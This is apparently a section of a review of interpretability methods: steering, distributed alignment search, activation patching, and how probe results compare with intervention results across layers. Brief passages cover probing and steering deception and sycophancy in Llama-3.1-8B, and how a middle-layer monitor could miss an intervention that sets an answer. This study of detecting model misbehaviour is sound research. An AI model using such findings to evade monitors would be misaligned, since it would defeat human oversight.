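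The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural difference between shuffled and correct prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. They produced 54% and 82% of the effect of restoring the correct prompt's state at that layer and all later ones. Scaled down to the natural length, they produced 0.7% and 1.7%. Replacing the state at that one layer with the state from the correct prompt also did almost nothing. So the steering did not work by recreating the state the model reaches when it performs the task, at least at that layer and token. The natural task information may lie at other positions, where this experiment would have missed it. The experimenters had also selected both settings because steering worked well there.

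### When a part does more than the whole

A learned direction often moves the output further than replacing the entire state that contains it. For example, Tanyel and Ayvaz took the published scores from CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, and divided those for DAS by those for whole-state patching. The median ratio was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz offer an alternative to the obvious explanation, which is that DAS isolates the variable more cleanly from the rest of the state.

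For a small change v in the state, the output score changes by about w·v, where the gradient w measures how strongly the score responds to each number. An interchange splits Δ, the difference between the source and base states, into a part along the chosen direction and a rest at right angles to it. Therefore

w·Δ = w·Δ_part + w·Δ_rest

If we ignore any curvature in the score, the effects of the two pieces add up to the effect of the whole. One piece can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the other moves the score in the opposite direction.

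Suppose the score is 2x + 3.46y, and switching the input raises x from 0 to 2 but leaves y at 0. DAS might learn the direction (0.87, 0.5).

| What the experimenter copies | Change in x | Change in y | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Part along the learned direction | 1.5 | 0.87 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| The rest | 0.5 | −0.87 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

Half of the learned part's effect comes from y, which the input never changes. The remaining part has a negative effect because it returns y to 0. An interchange along x alone would give exactly 4, so the direction with the larger effect describes the variable less well.

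No other single direction does better than 6 here. When all pairs of inputs share one gradient direction, the largest possible ratio of part to whole is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the average change in the state. In the example θ is 60° and the ratio is 1.5. At the last state before the output, across tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7°, for which the formula gives about 3.3. A network therefore leaves plenty of room for inflated effects, and an objective that rewards larger effects will tend to find them.

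The usual objective for distributed alignment search (DAS) rewards directions whose effect exceeds the total effect, because it keeps improving as the source run's answer becomes more probable. To test the objective's influence, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the total effect. With the usual objective, the directions had a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. They then changed only the objective, to one that penalises any difference from the total effect. From the same starting directions, DAS now found directions whose effects differed from the total effect by a median of 3%.

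Results inside the network were similar. In six small models, DAS with the usual objective had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. Most of those changes were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect. Changing the objective's target to each site's own whole-state effect removed most of the excess.

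An objective aimed at a particular number will naturally tend to reach it, so matching the whole-state effect doesn't show that a direction is the right one. What the comparison shows is that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on what the experimenter asked for. (They ran this test on their own models and did not recalculate CausalGym's scores. CausalGym's code also mixed up token positions in a way that affected 19 tasks, but DAS still beat whole-state patching on all of them after a correction, at the five model sizes they re-ran.)

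Much of the excess effect inside the network acts through attention. In a test on Qwen2.5-0.5B with the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", replacing the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 shifted the model's sentiment prediction by about 9% of the total effect, while changing only the DAS direction shifted it by 86%. When the experimenters held all later attention weights at their base values, the DAS effect fell to 9%. The DAS intervention had worked mainly by making later positions attend more to "cherished", which replacing the whole state did not do.

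Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of whole-state patching beside every learned effect, and treating any excess over it as a product of the training objective. This is a useful check on size, but a misleading direction can pass it, as the one in the three-number network above would, because its effect exactly equals that of the whole state. Untrained directions can also exceed the whole-state effect. Inside the network, the difference between class averages produced 0.88 times that effect and the average gradient 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them produced 2.11 times. The excess therefore depends on which direction the experimenter patches, and the usual DAS objective favours directions with a large excess. Steering vectors usually come from differences between class averages, which showed no general excess here, but this result is for interchanges and may not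 carry over to steering.

### Planting pathways to see whether DAS finds them

Nobody can say which successful interventions in an ordinary model worked through a dormant pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. A simple planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP and u is a direction. They set b above the highest value of u·x on any prompt in their test set. The unit is therefore silent on all those prompts, and the model's answers to them stay the same. An intervention that pushes u·x past b switches the unit on, and the unit then shifts the scores. Running the same intervention with the planted units disabled reveals how much of the result they supplied.

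In the gender task, the model had to supply a pronoun after text like "The king from Paris said that". In the agreement task, it had to supply "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet". In 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the gender task, the planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. On the agreement task, that share ranged from 0.2–7% in GPT-2 to 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

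These figures apply to pathways that push individual neurons outside their natural range. When Liu and Chen kept every neuron within its natural range, so that only the combination was unnatural, the share on the gender task was 6% to 25%. They had also made the pathways powerful, so the percentages show what an optimiser does when an easy shortcut exists, not how often real models contain one.

The experiment also weakens the idea that a patching result can be trusted if the patched state stays close to natural ones. On the gender task, patches that worked through a planted pathway typically produced states closer to natural ones than patches that worked through the genuine mechanism. Distance from the nearest natural state identified the planted-pathway successes with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. A plausible reason is that the planted units let a small change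 to the state alter the answer, while the natural mechanism needed a larger one.

Liu and Chen check the later layers instead. They record the range of each later MLP neuron in natural runs that give the same answer, repeat the intervention with every neuron held within its range, and measure how much of the effect on the decision disappears. This gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that push neurons out of range. In GPT-2, they also trained DAS with a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers. The share of its successes on the gender task that relied on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while its success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

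They then applied the check to unmodified models. They counted a success as suspicious if holding the neurons in range removed more than a typical natural margin. For whole-state patching, average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen2.5-7B. This is the best evidence so far that the usual interventions don't commonly work through dormant neurons.

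The exception was restricted DAS, which could not use the direction that ordinary DAS had found or the main directions of variation in the state. On the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes were suspicious (49 of 154 in one version and 47 of 155 in another). These are only candidates, since later layers may react to the check itself and exaggerate the dependence. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS succeeded far more often, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. The natural signal there probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

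Inflated effects could still be widespread despite the low rate of suspicious neurons, because the check can miss them. Liu and Chen tried it on successes they knew depended on planted pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of those that pushed neurons out of their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% of those that used unnatural combinations of neurons within those ranges. It also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it misses anything carried by attention or located at other tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that attention accounted for more than half of DAS's excess inside the network.

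### What evidence of use would look like

One response is to make weaker claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often support claims of one kind with evidence of another. They classify both the claims and the evidence using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates questions about association, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

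| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer | Refusal is decodable at this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the state changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will also work on new attempts to trick the model |
| In one run where the model complied, a specific change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that run | The same change works on other inputs |

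By this standard, the confidence steering in Gemma 3 27B belongs in the middle row. It supports a claim about what happens to abstention when someone changes the state, but leaves open whether the model normally decides that way. Sorting claims like this would remove some disagreements, including part of the one between Makelov and Wu, but evidence about how the model normally decides would still be missing.

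Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a stricter control for claims about a particular variable. In the experiments, a sentence before each question said that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet the explanations the models gave after answering seldom mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the models used the expert's choice internally while explaining their answers.

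In one test, nearly all of an intervention's effect came from inserting a state from another run, regardless of which option that state encoded. Copying states from the answering run into the explaining run moved the output by 0.194, and copying states from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189. Without the second measurement, the first would have looked like evidence that the model uses the encoded option.

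In another experiment, on Llama-3.2-3B, a fitted direction recovered the named option with R² = 0.95. Removing the state's component along this direction moved the model's next-word probabilities 0.28% of the way to where changing the expert's choice would have moved them. Random directions with the same statistical spread as the model's states had a smaller effect, and that comparison alone would have suggested that the encoded option influenced the output. But when Eftekharizadeh repeated the whole fitting procedure with scrambled labels, so that the direction could not encode the named option, the resulting direction still reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

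The proposed standard therefore counts only the excess over a control that goes through the same procedure without the variable's identity:

specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the scrambled control

The real intervention passes only if its effect is clearly different from zero and the control intervention reproduces less than half of that effect, allowing for sampling error. The experimenter must also report how far each intervention moved the state, because two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes.

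A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one interchange test, but the real edits were about three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the random ones, which might explain the result. Eftekharizadeh interprets a failure as "not established", since the model may use the variable at another site or in another form. All the fitted directions had tiny effects, so these experiments show that the standard can reject a weak claim, but not yet that it can clearly confirm a true one.

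Shih and colleagues devised a positive test of whether later steps compute with the edited value. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one, including a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal representation of that bit just after the model had read it, without changing the text. If the model uses the internal value, it should apply the next move to the edited bit, and the rules of the task determine exactly what the result should be.

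The model gave that result in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the experimenters kept the edit and changed the next move, the result changed to match. They also inserted a state from another run in which the next step had led to a different result. The output matched the current move in 80% of those cases and the other run's result in 20%. An edit that merely pushed the output towards one answer would not produce this pattern. A second model, Mistral-7B, gave the predicted result in 93% and 94% of cases.

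This is much stronger evidence of use than a changed answer, because the same edit has different, predictable effects depending on what comes next. Getting such evidence requires a variable with a known rule for how later steps should use it. Board positions and running totals have such rules, but nobody has written one down for confidence or truthfulness.

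## Whether the layer where a variable is readable is the layer where it is used

For most variables, nobody has a rule for how later steps should use them, so researchers often make a simpler comparison. At each layer, they measure how accurately a probe reads the variable and how much an intervention changes the output. If a model used a variable wherever a probe could read it, the two measures would rise and fall together across layers. In several recent studies they peak at different layers, and the studies disagree about which peak comes first.

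Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how a model infers its conversation partner's expertise. They used dialogues about research plans in which language models played personas at four levels of expertise. Probes decoded the partner's expertise best in the early layers, but their accuracy fell nearly to chance before the middle of the network. The researchers then injected the difference between levels of expertise into the model's states and measured how far it moved a fixed readout at a late layer. The injection barely moved the readout at the layer where the probes did best. When injected past the midpoint, the same difference carried through to the readout almost completely, and its effect was more than ten times as large.

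### What each curve measures

At any layer l, we can split a network into the part that produces the state and the part that turns the state into an output:

hₗ = fₗ(x)

y = gₗ(hₗ)

A probe at layer l depends only on fₗ, so its score would stay the same if every later layer were replaced. An intervention at layer l tests how gₗ responds to a changed state. Training favours earlier layers that compute what later layers use, but it doesn't fix how many layers lie between the one that computes a variable and the one that uses it.

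Kulumba, Vimont and Romary (2026) found a clear mismatch between where information is readable and where it is used in models that attribute texts to authors. The models had the same starting network and training data and differed only in how they scored the similarity of two texts. Features of style such as word length and punctuation were about equally readable at every layer of every model. But interventions showed that the models consolidated information about authorship in early to middle layers if the scorer averaged all the token states, and in later layers if it compared tokens individually.

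The layer where a variable is used also depends on the model's architecture. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models solve problems stated in words and removed a direction that separates text from images. In Chameleon-7B, which has one vocabulary for text and images, removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 percentage points but did not lower accuracy on a logic task. In Liquid, a language model adapted to images by later training, the effect peaked at layer 27.

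### Why later edits tend to look stronger

If an experimenter adds δ to the state at layer l, the state at the same position in a later layer L changes by

Δh_L = δ + Δuₗ₊₁ + … + Δu_L

where each Δu is the change that the edit causes in what one later layer adds. If no later layer responds, δ arrives intact. So when an early edit leaves a late readout almost unmoved, either later layers have written something that cancels it, or the readout doesn't measure the form that the variable takes in early layers. Cancellation does happen, as with the edits to Othello-GPT's board that attention partly undid.

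A late edit leaves fewer layers that could reprocess the change, which biases measured effects upward in later layers, whatever the variable is. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) took prompts that differed in time horizon, such as "this week" and "in a decade", and patched the whole state from one run into the other at each layer. The effect grew with depth in all seven language models they tested, with a rank correlation of at least 0.69 and usually at least 0.95. They attribute this growth to the shrinking number of remaining layers, and don't count it as evidence about how the models handle time.

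Gupta and Shenk corrected the effect of an interchange along a single time direction by dividing it by the effect of the whole-state patch at the same layer. In Pythia-12B and Gemma 2 2B, this ratio fell with depth even though the whole-state effect rose. In these two models, a single direction accounts for most of the effect in earlier layers, and other differences between the prompts matter more in later layers. Not all of the other models followed this trend.

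The same bias may explain part of the result for expertise. Okamoto and Sarti report that a random control with matched content placed the transition at the same early layer. If random differences also begin to come through there, the transition reflects how this network passes on changes in general. The readout is also an internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would give its partner different advice, and whether expertise controls what the model writes is still unknown. The test covered one model and artificial dialogues, so it is best taken as a guide to where an injected difference survives.

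### Number magnitude shows the opposite order

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that changing a model's representation of magnitude had an effect in early layers, while the structure of that representation peaked in later layers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly picked the larger of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", 78.6% of the time. Cacioli fitted a direction that tracks the logarithm of a number, shifted the model's hidden state along it, and compared the effect with that of shifts along 10 random directions.

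At layer 5, the fitted direction shifted the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.1 times as much as the random directions did. At layer 23, its effect was only 1.2 times theirs. Yet the geometry is clearest at layer 23, where the distances between the states for different numbers best match the differences between the numbers' logarithms.

Probe accuracy could not have revealed this order, because the probe fitted perfectly at every layer. It had 4,096 dimensions to fit just 26 values, from 1 to 1,000. With that much freedom many different directions fit equally well, so the one Cacioli pushed along may not be the one the model uses. (Cacioli did check that the main direction of variation among the numbers also tracked their size.)

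The evidence for an early effect is modest. A shift of 2.8 points would change few answers, and the comparison was exploratory. Cacioli had planned to use pairs of ordinary numerals, but the models got nearly all of those right, so an intervention had little room to change the results. In Mistral-7B the contrast between layers was much weaker, with ratios of 2.9 at layer 13 and 2.3 at layer 22. The size of Llama's late effect is unclear because it is 1.1 points in the paper's text but 0.1 in its table.

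The late effect may be weak because the model has already compared the numbers by layer 23, and their sizes simply remain in the residual stream afterwards. Cacioli suggests that the late structure may help the model predict later words that depend on magnitude. But the late layers may still use magnitude in a non-linear form, or along several directions at once, which a push along one direction would miss. The direction also came from sentences with numerals, such as "The number 47 is a quantity", while the questions used phrases like "three dozen". If late layers represent the two formats differently, that difference alone would make the push fail there.

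In the arithmetic transformer that Darade and Thorat trained, the positions that print the answer must get the digit position D from its token, and they get nearly all the information they use from that token by layer 3. Blocking their attention to the token in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%. Extending the block back to layer 2 lowered accuracy to 91.04%, and extending it to layer 1 lowered it to 35.06%, close to the 32.06% that remained with every layer blocked. Probes still read the quotient well from the token's later states, but editing those states would be too late to change the answer.

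### The best layers for detecting and steering behaviour

A similar order appears for safety-relevant variables. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) looked for the best layers to detect and to steer three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The behaviours included high-stakes awareness, which means recognising that a situation could have serious consequences, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim.

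| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best five layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes awareness | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For high-stakes awareness and sycophancy, detection worked best nine or ten layers after the end of the steering block. For deception, the best detection layer matched the steering block, but this is less informative because detection was almost perfect at every layer from 11 to 20 (an AUROC of at least 0.996). In another model, probing and steering agreed at layer 15, which supports the control view, but such agreement evidently doesn't hold for every variable. A forum post, *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, likewise reports a gap of about six layers for personality traits but none for syntax.

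Bajwa and Poesio's method for choosing steering layers probably favours early ones. They showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, steered only the transcript's tokens, and asked whether the behaviour was present. Their score was the shift in the probability of "YES" minus that of "NO" at the end of the question. That final position gets information about the transcript only through attention, so steering has to change the transcript's tokens before attention moves that information. A probe can still detect the information ten layers later.

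The score also measures the model's judgement of a transcript, which can differ from its own behaviour. Another model rated the behaviour in replies written under steering from 1 to 10. On the two deception tests with unfamiliar scenarios, the ratings moved by at most 1.4 points. For sycophancy, one steering strength raised the rating from about 1 to more than 9, but the yes/no score moved in the opposite direction and the replies became much less coherent. The table therefore shows which layers to steer to change how the model judges a text, and the best layers for changing its behaviour could be different.

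### When the information moves to another token

The comparisons so far were between layers, but information also moves between positions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports this in a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. This one had 12 layers and an extra token, called CLS, and it computed its answer from the final state of that token.

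Huang and Chang patched single tokens between images with different numbers of objects and trained probes to read the total count from the same kinds of token.

| Token and depth | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Weakly | Yes |
| Object, final layers | Yes, with over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Yes, with about 90% accuracy | No |
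| CLS, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The result in the first row is the most surprising, because the patched object was present in both images. When one image contained a square and a rectangle and the other contained only the square, copying the square's middle-layer state from the first image into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2. That state must have contained information about the rest of the first image.

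It did not contain an exact count, however. When the source image contained three objects and the other image one, patching the shared object raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. This fits the weak probe result. The probe was also a harder test than the patch, because it required predicting the exact count from 1 to 10 with only about 750 training images. A state can contain enough information to raise an answer from 1 to 2 but not enough for a probe to recover the total.

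Huang and Chang explain the other rows through attention, though they call their account preliminary. In the middle layers, the CLS token already encodes a good estimate of the count, but object tokens are still adding to it. If an experimenter replaces the estimate, the object tokens from the original image correct it in the following layers. By the final layers, the CLS token has stopped receiving information about the count, so changing the object tokens no longer matters. At the very last layer, the architecture guarantees that changing them has no effect. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images in a single trained network.

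Language models show the same kind of hand-over. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes swapping states between a base model and its fine-tuned version while they judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. Swapping the states at the text had no effect from layer 14 onwards, while swapping the states after the text transferred the difference between the models from layer 12 onwards. In *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), patching a decisive token in a model's written reasoning stopped having an effect in later layers, at the point where patching the tokens immediately before the answer began to have one. Testing only one of these positions would make the variable seem to suddenly stop or start mattering.

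### Whole-state patches near the output

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train small language models to play tic-tac-toe. In a 28-layer model, probes at a middle layer could perfectly decode whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. To find where the model's move is determined, they took 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves. They ran the model on one board from each pair and replaced its whole state at the answer position with the state from the other.

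With the other board's state patched in at layer 25, the model chose that board's best move in 66 of the 100 cases, compared with 10 without a patch and 12 with a state from an unrelated board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

The unrelated boards show that the patch transferred something specific to the paired board. Because the patched layer is so close to the output, this could be the layout of the board, an evaluation of the possible moves, or just the number of the move the model had already chosen. A patch at the last layer always transfers the model's choice completely, and the figure of 66 may already be close to what such a patch would produce. The best of these models found the best move only about three quarters of the time, so copying its choice would often miss the best move, unless the researchers had picked pairs that the model got right.

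*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) calls the last position before the answer a "bottleneck" and uses patches there to test for late consolidation. That description fits the tic-tac-toe result well, since whatever determines the move has reached the answer position by layer 25.

The middle of the network may still help choose a move, even though patching failed at layers 13, 17 and 21. The original board was still available at other positions, and attention in later layers could bring it in after the patch. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives this explanation for a similar result with instructions. Patching a single position had no effect in layers 0 to 17, because later layers could still get the instruction from other positions, but it had an effect from layer 18.

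Nagar and Tan also steered along the middle-layer direction for whose turn it was. The model's move did not change, although steering by the same amount in random directions disrupted it. They conclude that the model does not compute the move from this direction. That seems right at the site they steered, but the best move usually depends on whose turn it is, so a model that plays well has to get this information somewhere, perhaps from the earlier tokens that state it.

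A site can also matter far more than the variables that probes read there. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this in a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Interventions on the network's full state had large effects, but removing the directions that probes had found had about as little effect as removing random ones.

### Steering towards answers that decoders cannot find

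A direction can also steer a model where no decoder finds the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or forming a past tense, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the model's average state on 15 prompts with worked examples minus its average state on 15 prompts without them. Nadaf then looked for the answers with the logit lens, which converts a state from an earlier layer into token scores the same way the model converts its final state. A task counted as decodable if, at some layer, the correct token ranked in the top ten in more than 10% of cases.

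In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the lens failed at every layer, while only three showed the reverse. For capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering with an injection at layer 4 reached 88.0% accuracy, but the lens found the answer in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. A non-linear probe, which had to beat a control with shuffled labels, recovered the answer in five of the 10 combinations, and every decoder failed in the other five.

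But the vector specifies which task to perform, while the decoders were used to search for the result. Nadaf likewise interprets the vectors as instructions that later layers carry out. The vectors usually worked best when injected in early layers, whereas answers could first be read with the lens at around layers 22 to 36, if at all. A fairer comparison would use a probe for the task itself, which would probably succeed because the vector is the difference between average states with and without the task.

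Some of the gap may also come from the scoring. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in a few generated tokens, while the lens score counted only one particular token in the next position. For capitals, the lens score peaked at the last layer, where the lens shows the model's own next-token scores. A low value there means that the unsteered model rarely ranked the expected token highly, which is not evidence of a hidden answer. Even during steering, the expected token reached the top ten in at most 7.8% of cases. If that measurement included the last layer, the model must often have begun its correct answers with some other token.

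This study shows that someone who monitors a model by looking for its answer in the middle layers could miss an intervention that will determine that answer. It doesn't establish that a variable can control an answer while remaining unreadable.

### When a mismatch bears on control

If editing one variable alone changes the decision at one site but not at another, the variable still controls the decision, and the failure only rules out the second site as a place to intervene. This difference between sites can have several causes, and each needs a different experiment to test it.

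| Pattern | Possible cause | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| An early edit fails and a later one works | Later layers cancel or recompute the edited value | Repeat the edit after each later layer |
| An early edit fails and a later one works | Other positions still hold the old value | Edit all of those positions together |
| An early edit works and a later one fails | Later steps have already read the value | Block attention to that position from each layer onwards |
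| An early edit works and a later one fails | The model now represents the value differently | Learn a new direction at the later layer and test it on new inputs |
| Steering works but decoding fails | The decoder looks for a different variable | Train a probe for the variable that the edit changes |

The counting and tic-tac-toe experiments mainly show which sites matter, because each patch replaced a token's entire representation. The magnitude experiment comes closer to testing control, since it changed a single direction and compared the effect with that of changing random ones, but the effect was small and the direction was uncertain. The quotient at the D token is the strongest case against control in this group. Darade and Thorat's donor swaps covered every layer, so choosing a different layer could not have shown that the quotient had control by that route.

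## Whether a failed intervention shows that a variable is unused

Darade and Thorat could trust the negative result from swapping the quotient because the same method worked for the digit position. Most failed interventions, including the largest set so far, lack such a comparison.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied six sizes of the Pythia language model, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of task. In each case, Xun trained a logistic probe to read the target variable from the residual stream, then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the state at the same site. Xun then measured how much this changed the correct token's lead over the highest-scoring alternative.

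From step 1,000 of 143,000 onwards, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, steering along the probes' directions had an effect within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. Four of the five exceptions came in the first 2,000 steps and moved the score the wrong way. The fifth was a positive effect in the largest model at step 8,000, which had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of 48 random directions would also fall outside this range, so the exceptions are weak evidence that steering along the probes' directions had a real effect.

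Xun concludes that during training the variable becomes more prominent in the state while the output depends on it less. But many of the null results come from models that could not yet do the tasks. At step 2,000, the largest model's own answer scores predicted the correct label with an AUROC of only 0.51, and they reached 0.91 only at the end of training. A variable can't control a decision that the model has not learned to make. All six models also gave a null result at the final checkpoint, and those results are more informative.

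The pushes were also very weak. The largest average effect was 0.016 logits, and in the two largest models a typical random push moved the score further than that (0.029 and 0.033). If a push of this length does almost nothing in any direction, a comparison with random directions can't show that the probe's direction is unused. Xun reports that stronger pushes had no more effect, but does not list their strengths. The push's length was fixed, so its size relative to the model's state changed during training. In the largest model, the push was about 26 times the typical size of the state's component along the probe's direction at step 1,000, but less than half the typical size of that component at the end.

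Probe directions can have large effects in the same models. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) used 29 grammatical tasks and replaced the state's component along a logistic-probe direction with its value from another run, the source run. In the models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, this typically multiplied the odds of the source run's answer by 30 to 40, while random directions changed them by 3% or less. The tasks differed from Xun's, and each swap moved the state by the difference between the two runs along the direction instead of by a fixed length. The two studies are therefore compatible, but Xun's null results don't establish that probe directions in Pythia generally have little effect.

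### How a probe can point away from a variable the model uses

Pushing activations along a probe's direction tests whether the model uses a variable only if that direction matches the one the model uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows why the two directions may differ when the probe is fitted by least squares to predict a number.

They describe each state by its positions along the principal directions, a set of directions chosen so that positions along any two of them are uncorrelated. Let zⱼ be the position of example j along one such direction and fⱼ the value the probe should predict, both measured from their averages. Because the positions are uncorrelated, the probe's weight w on each direction can be found separately, by minimising

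Σⱼ(w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of this regularisation. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ / (Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ)

Dividing the top and bottom by the number of examples, n, turns the sums into a covariance and a variance:

w = cov / (variance + λ/n)

Without regularisation, a direction's weight is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction unrelated to the target has a true covariance of zero, but in a finite sample the covariance is typically about σ_z σ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the position and the target. The unregularised weight is then about

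σ_f / (σ_z√n)

So the less the states vary along an irrelevant direction, the more weight the probe puts on it. The table shows this for 8,000 examples and a target with a variance of 1. The first row is for a hypothetical direction that the model uses and that has a correlation of 0.3 with the target.

| Direction | Standard deviation | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
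| Used by the model | 1 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 1 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Irrelevant | 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

In the last row, the probe's weight of 1.1 on the quiet direction hardly affects its predictions, because typical positions along that direction are around 0.01 and so contribute only about 0.011. But the quiet direction accounts for about 93% of the squared length of the unregularised weight vector, so pushing the state along the probe's direction mostly moves it in a direction the model does not respond to.

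Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of people born between 1900 and 1999. In layer 8, they swapped the component of the state along a chosen direction, at the last token of a person's name, for another person's. The prompt continued with "was born in 19", and they calculated an expected decade from the model's probabilities for the next digit. Their intervention loss is the average squared difference between that decade and the second person's true decade of birth.

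| Direction | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Regularised probe | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| DAS | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

Intervening with the unregularised probe gave a loss of 13.7, the same as not intervening. Anyone who tested only that probe would have concluded that Llama-2-7B does not use the birth year at this site. But intervening with a probe trained on the same states for the same target, with a penalty on large weights, roughly halved the loss. The experimenters chose the penalty by its intervention loss on the same data, which biases the comparison a little in favour of the regularised probe, but they tried only about a dozen penalties and the difference is large. They also used DAS to search among the 100 directions on which the unregularised probe put most weight, and found none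 that changed the answer.

The regularised probe mostly ignored the largest principal direction, which had a variance of 25,570, so regularisation doesn't simply favour the directions along which states vary most.

Testing the probe on new examples would have exposed the problem in this case. On an 80/20 split, the unregularised probe's prediction error rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the regularised probe's error stayed at about 0.28. But such a test does not always reveal the problem. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, the unregularised probe predicted new examples about ten times as accurately as the regularised one, yet steering along the unregularised probe's directions did almost nothing. This is an extreme case, since 92% of that probe's squared weight lay on a single direction whose variance,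 10⁻¹⁸, may be little more than rounding error.

### Whether this explains the Pythia nulls

Xun used logistic probes, which Emneby and colleagues say their theory does not cover. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* gives the conditions under which the theory would still apply. If the states in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, logistic regression with enough data approaches the covariance-adjusted direction, Σ⁻¹Δμ, which can also give low-variance directions too much weight.

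If there are fewer training examples than dimensions and a plane can separate the classes perfectly, however, a logistic probe with a small penalty gives little weight to directions along which states barely vary. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the probe's direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and those low-variance directions can't widen that gap much. An AUROC of at least 0.99 suggests that Xun's classes were separable or nearly so, but Xun states neither the penalty nor the number of training examples.

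Arora and colleagues make a more direct comparison, because they also tested the covariance-adjusted direction in Pythia. In the models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, intervening along that direction changed the odds of the source answer by a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.5, compared with 30 to 40 for the logistic probe. The logistic probes did slightly better than the difference between the class averages. Each probe had only 400 training examples, far fewer than the number of dimensions in the state. Quiet directions are therefore a serious problem in these models for methods that divide by the variance, but apparently not for logistic probes in general. They may explain some of Xun's null results, though the size of the pushes seems a more likely cause.

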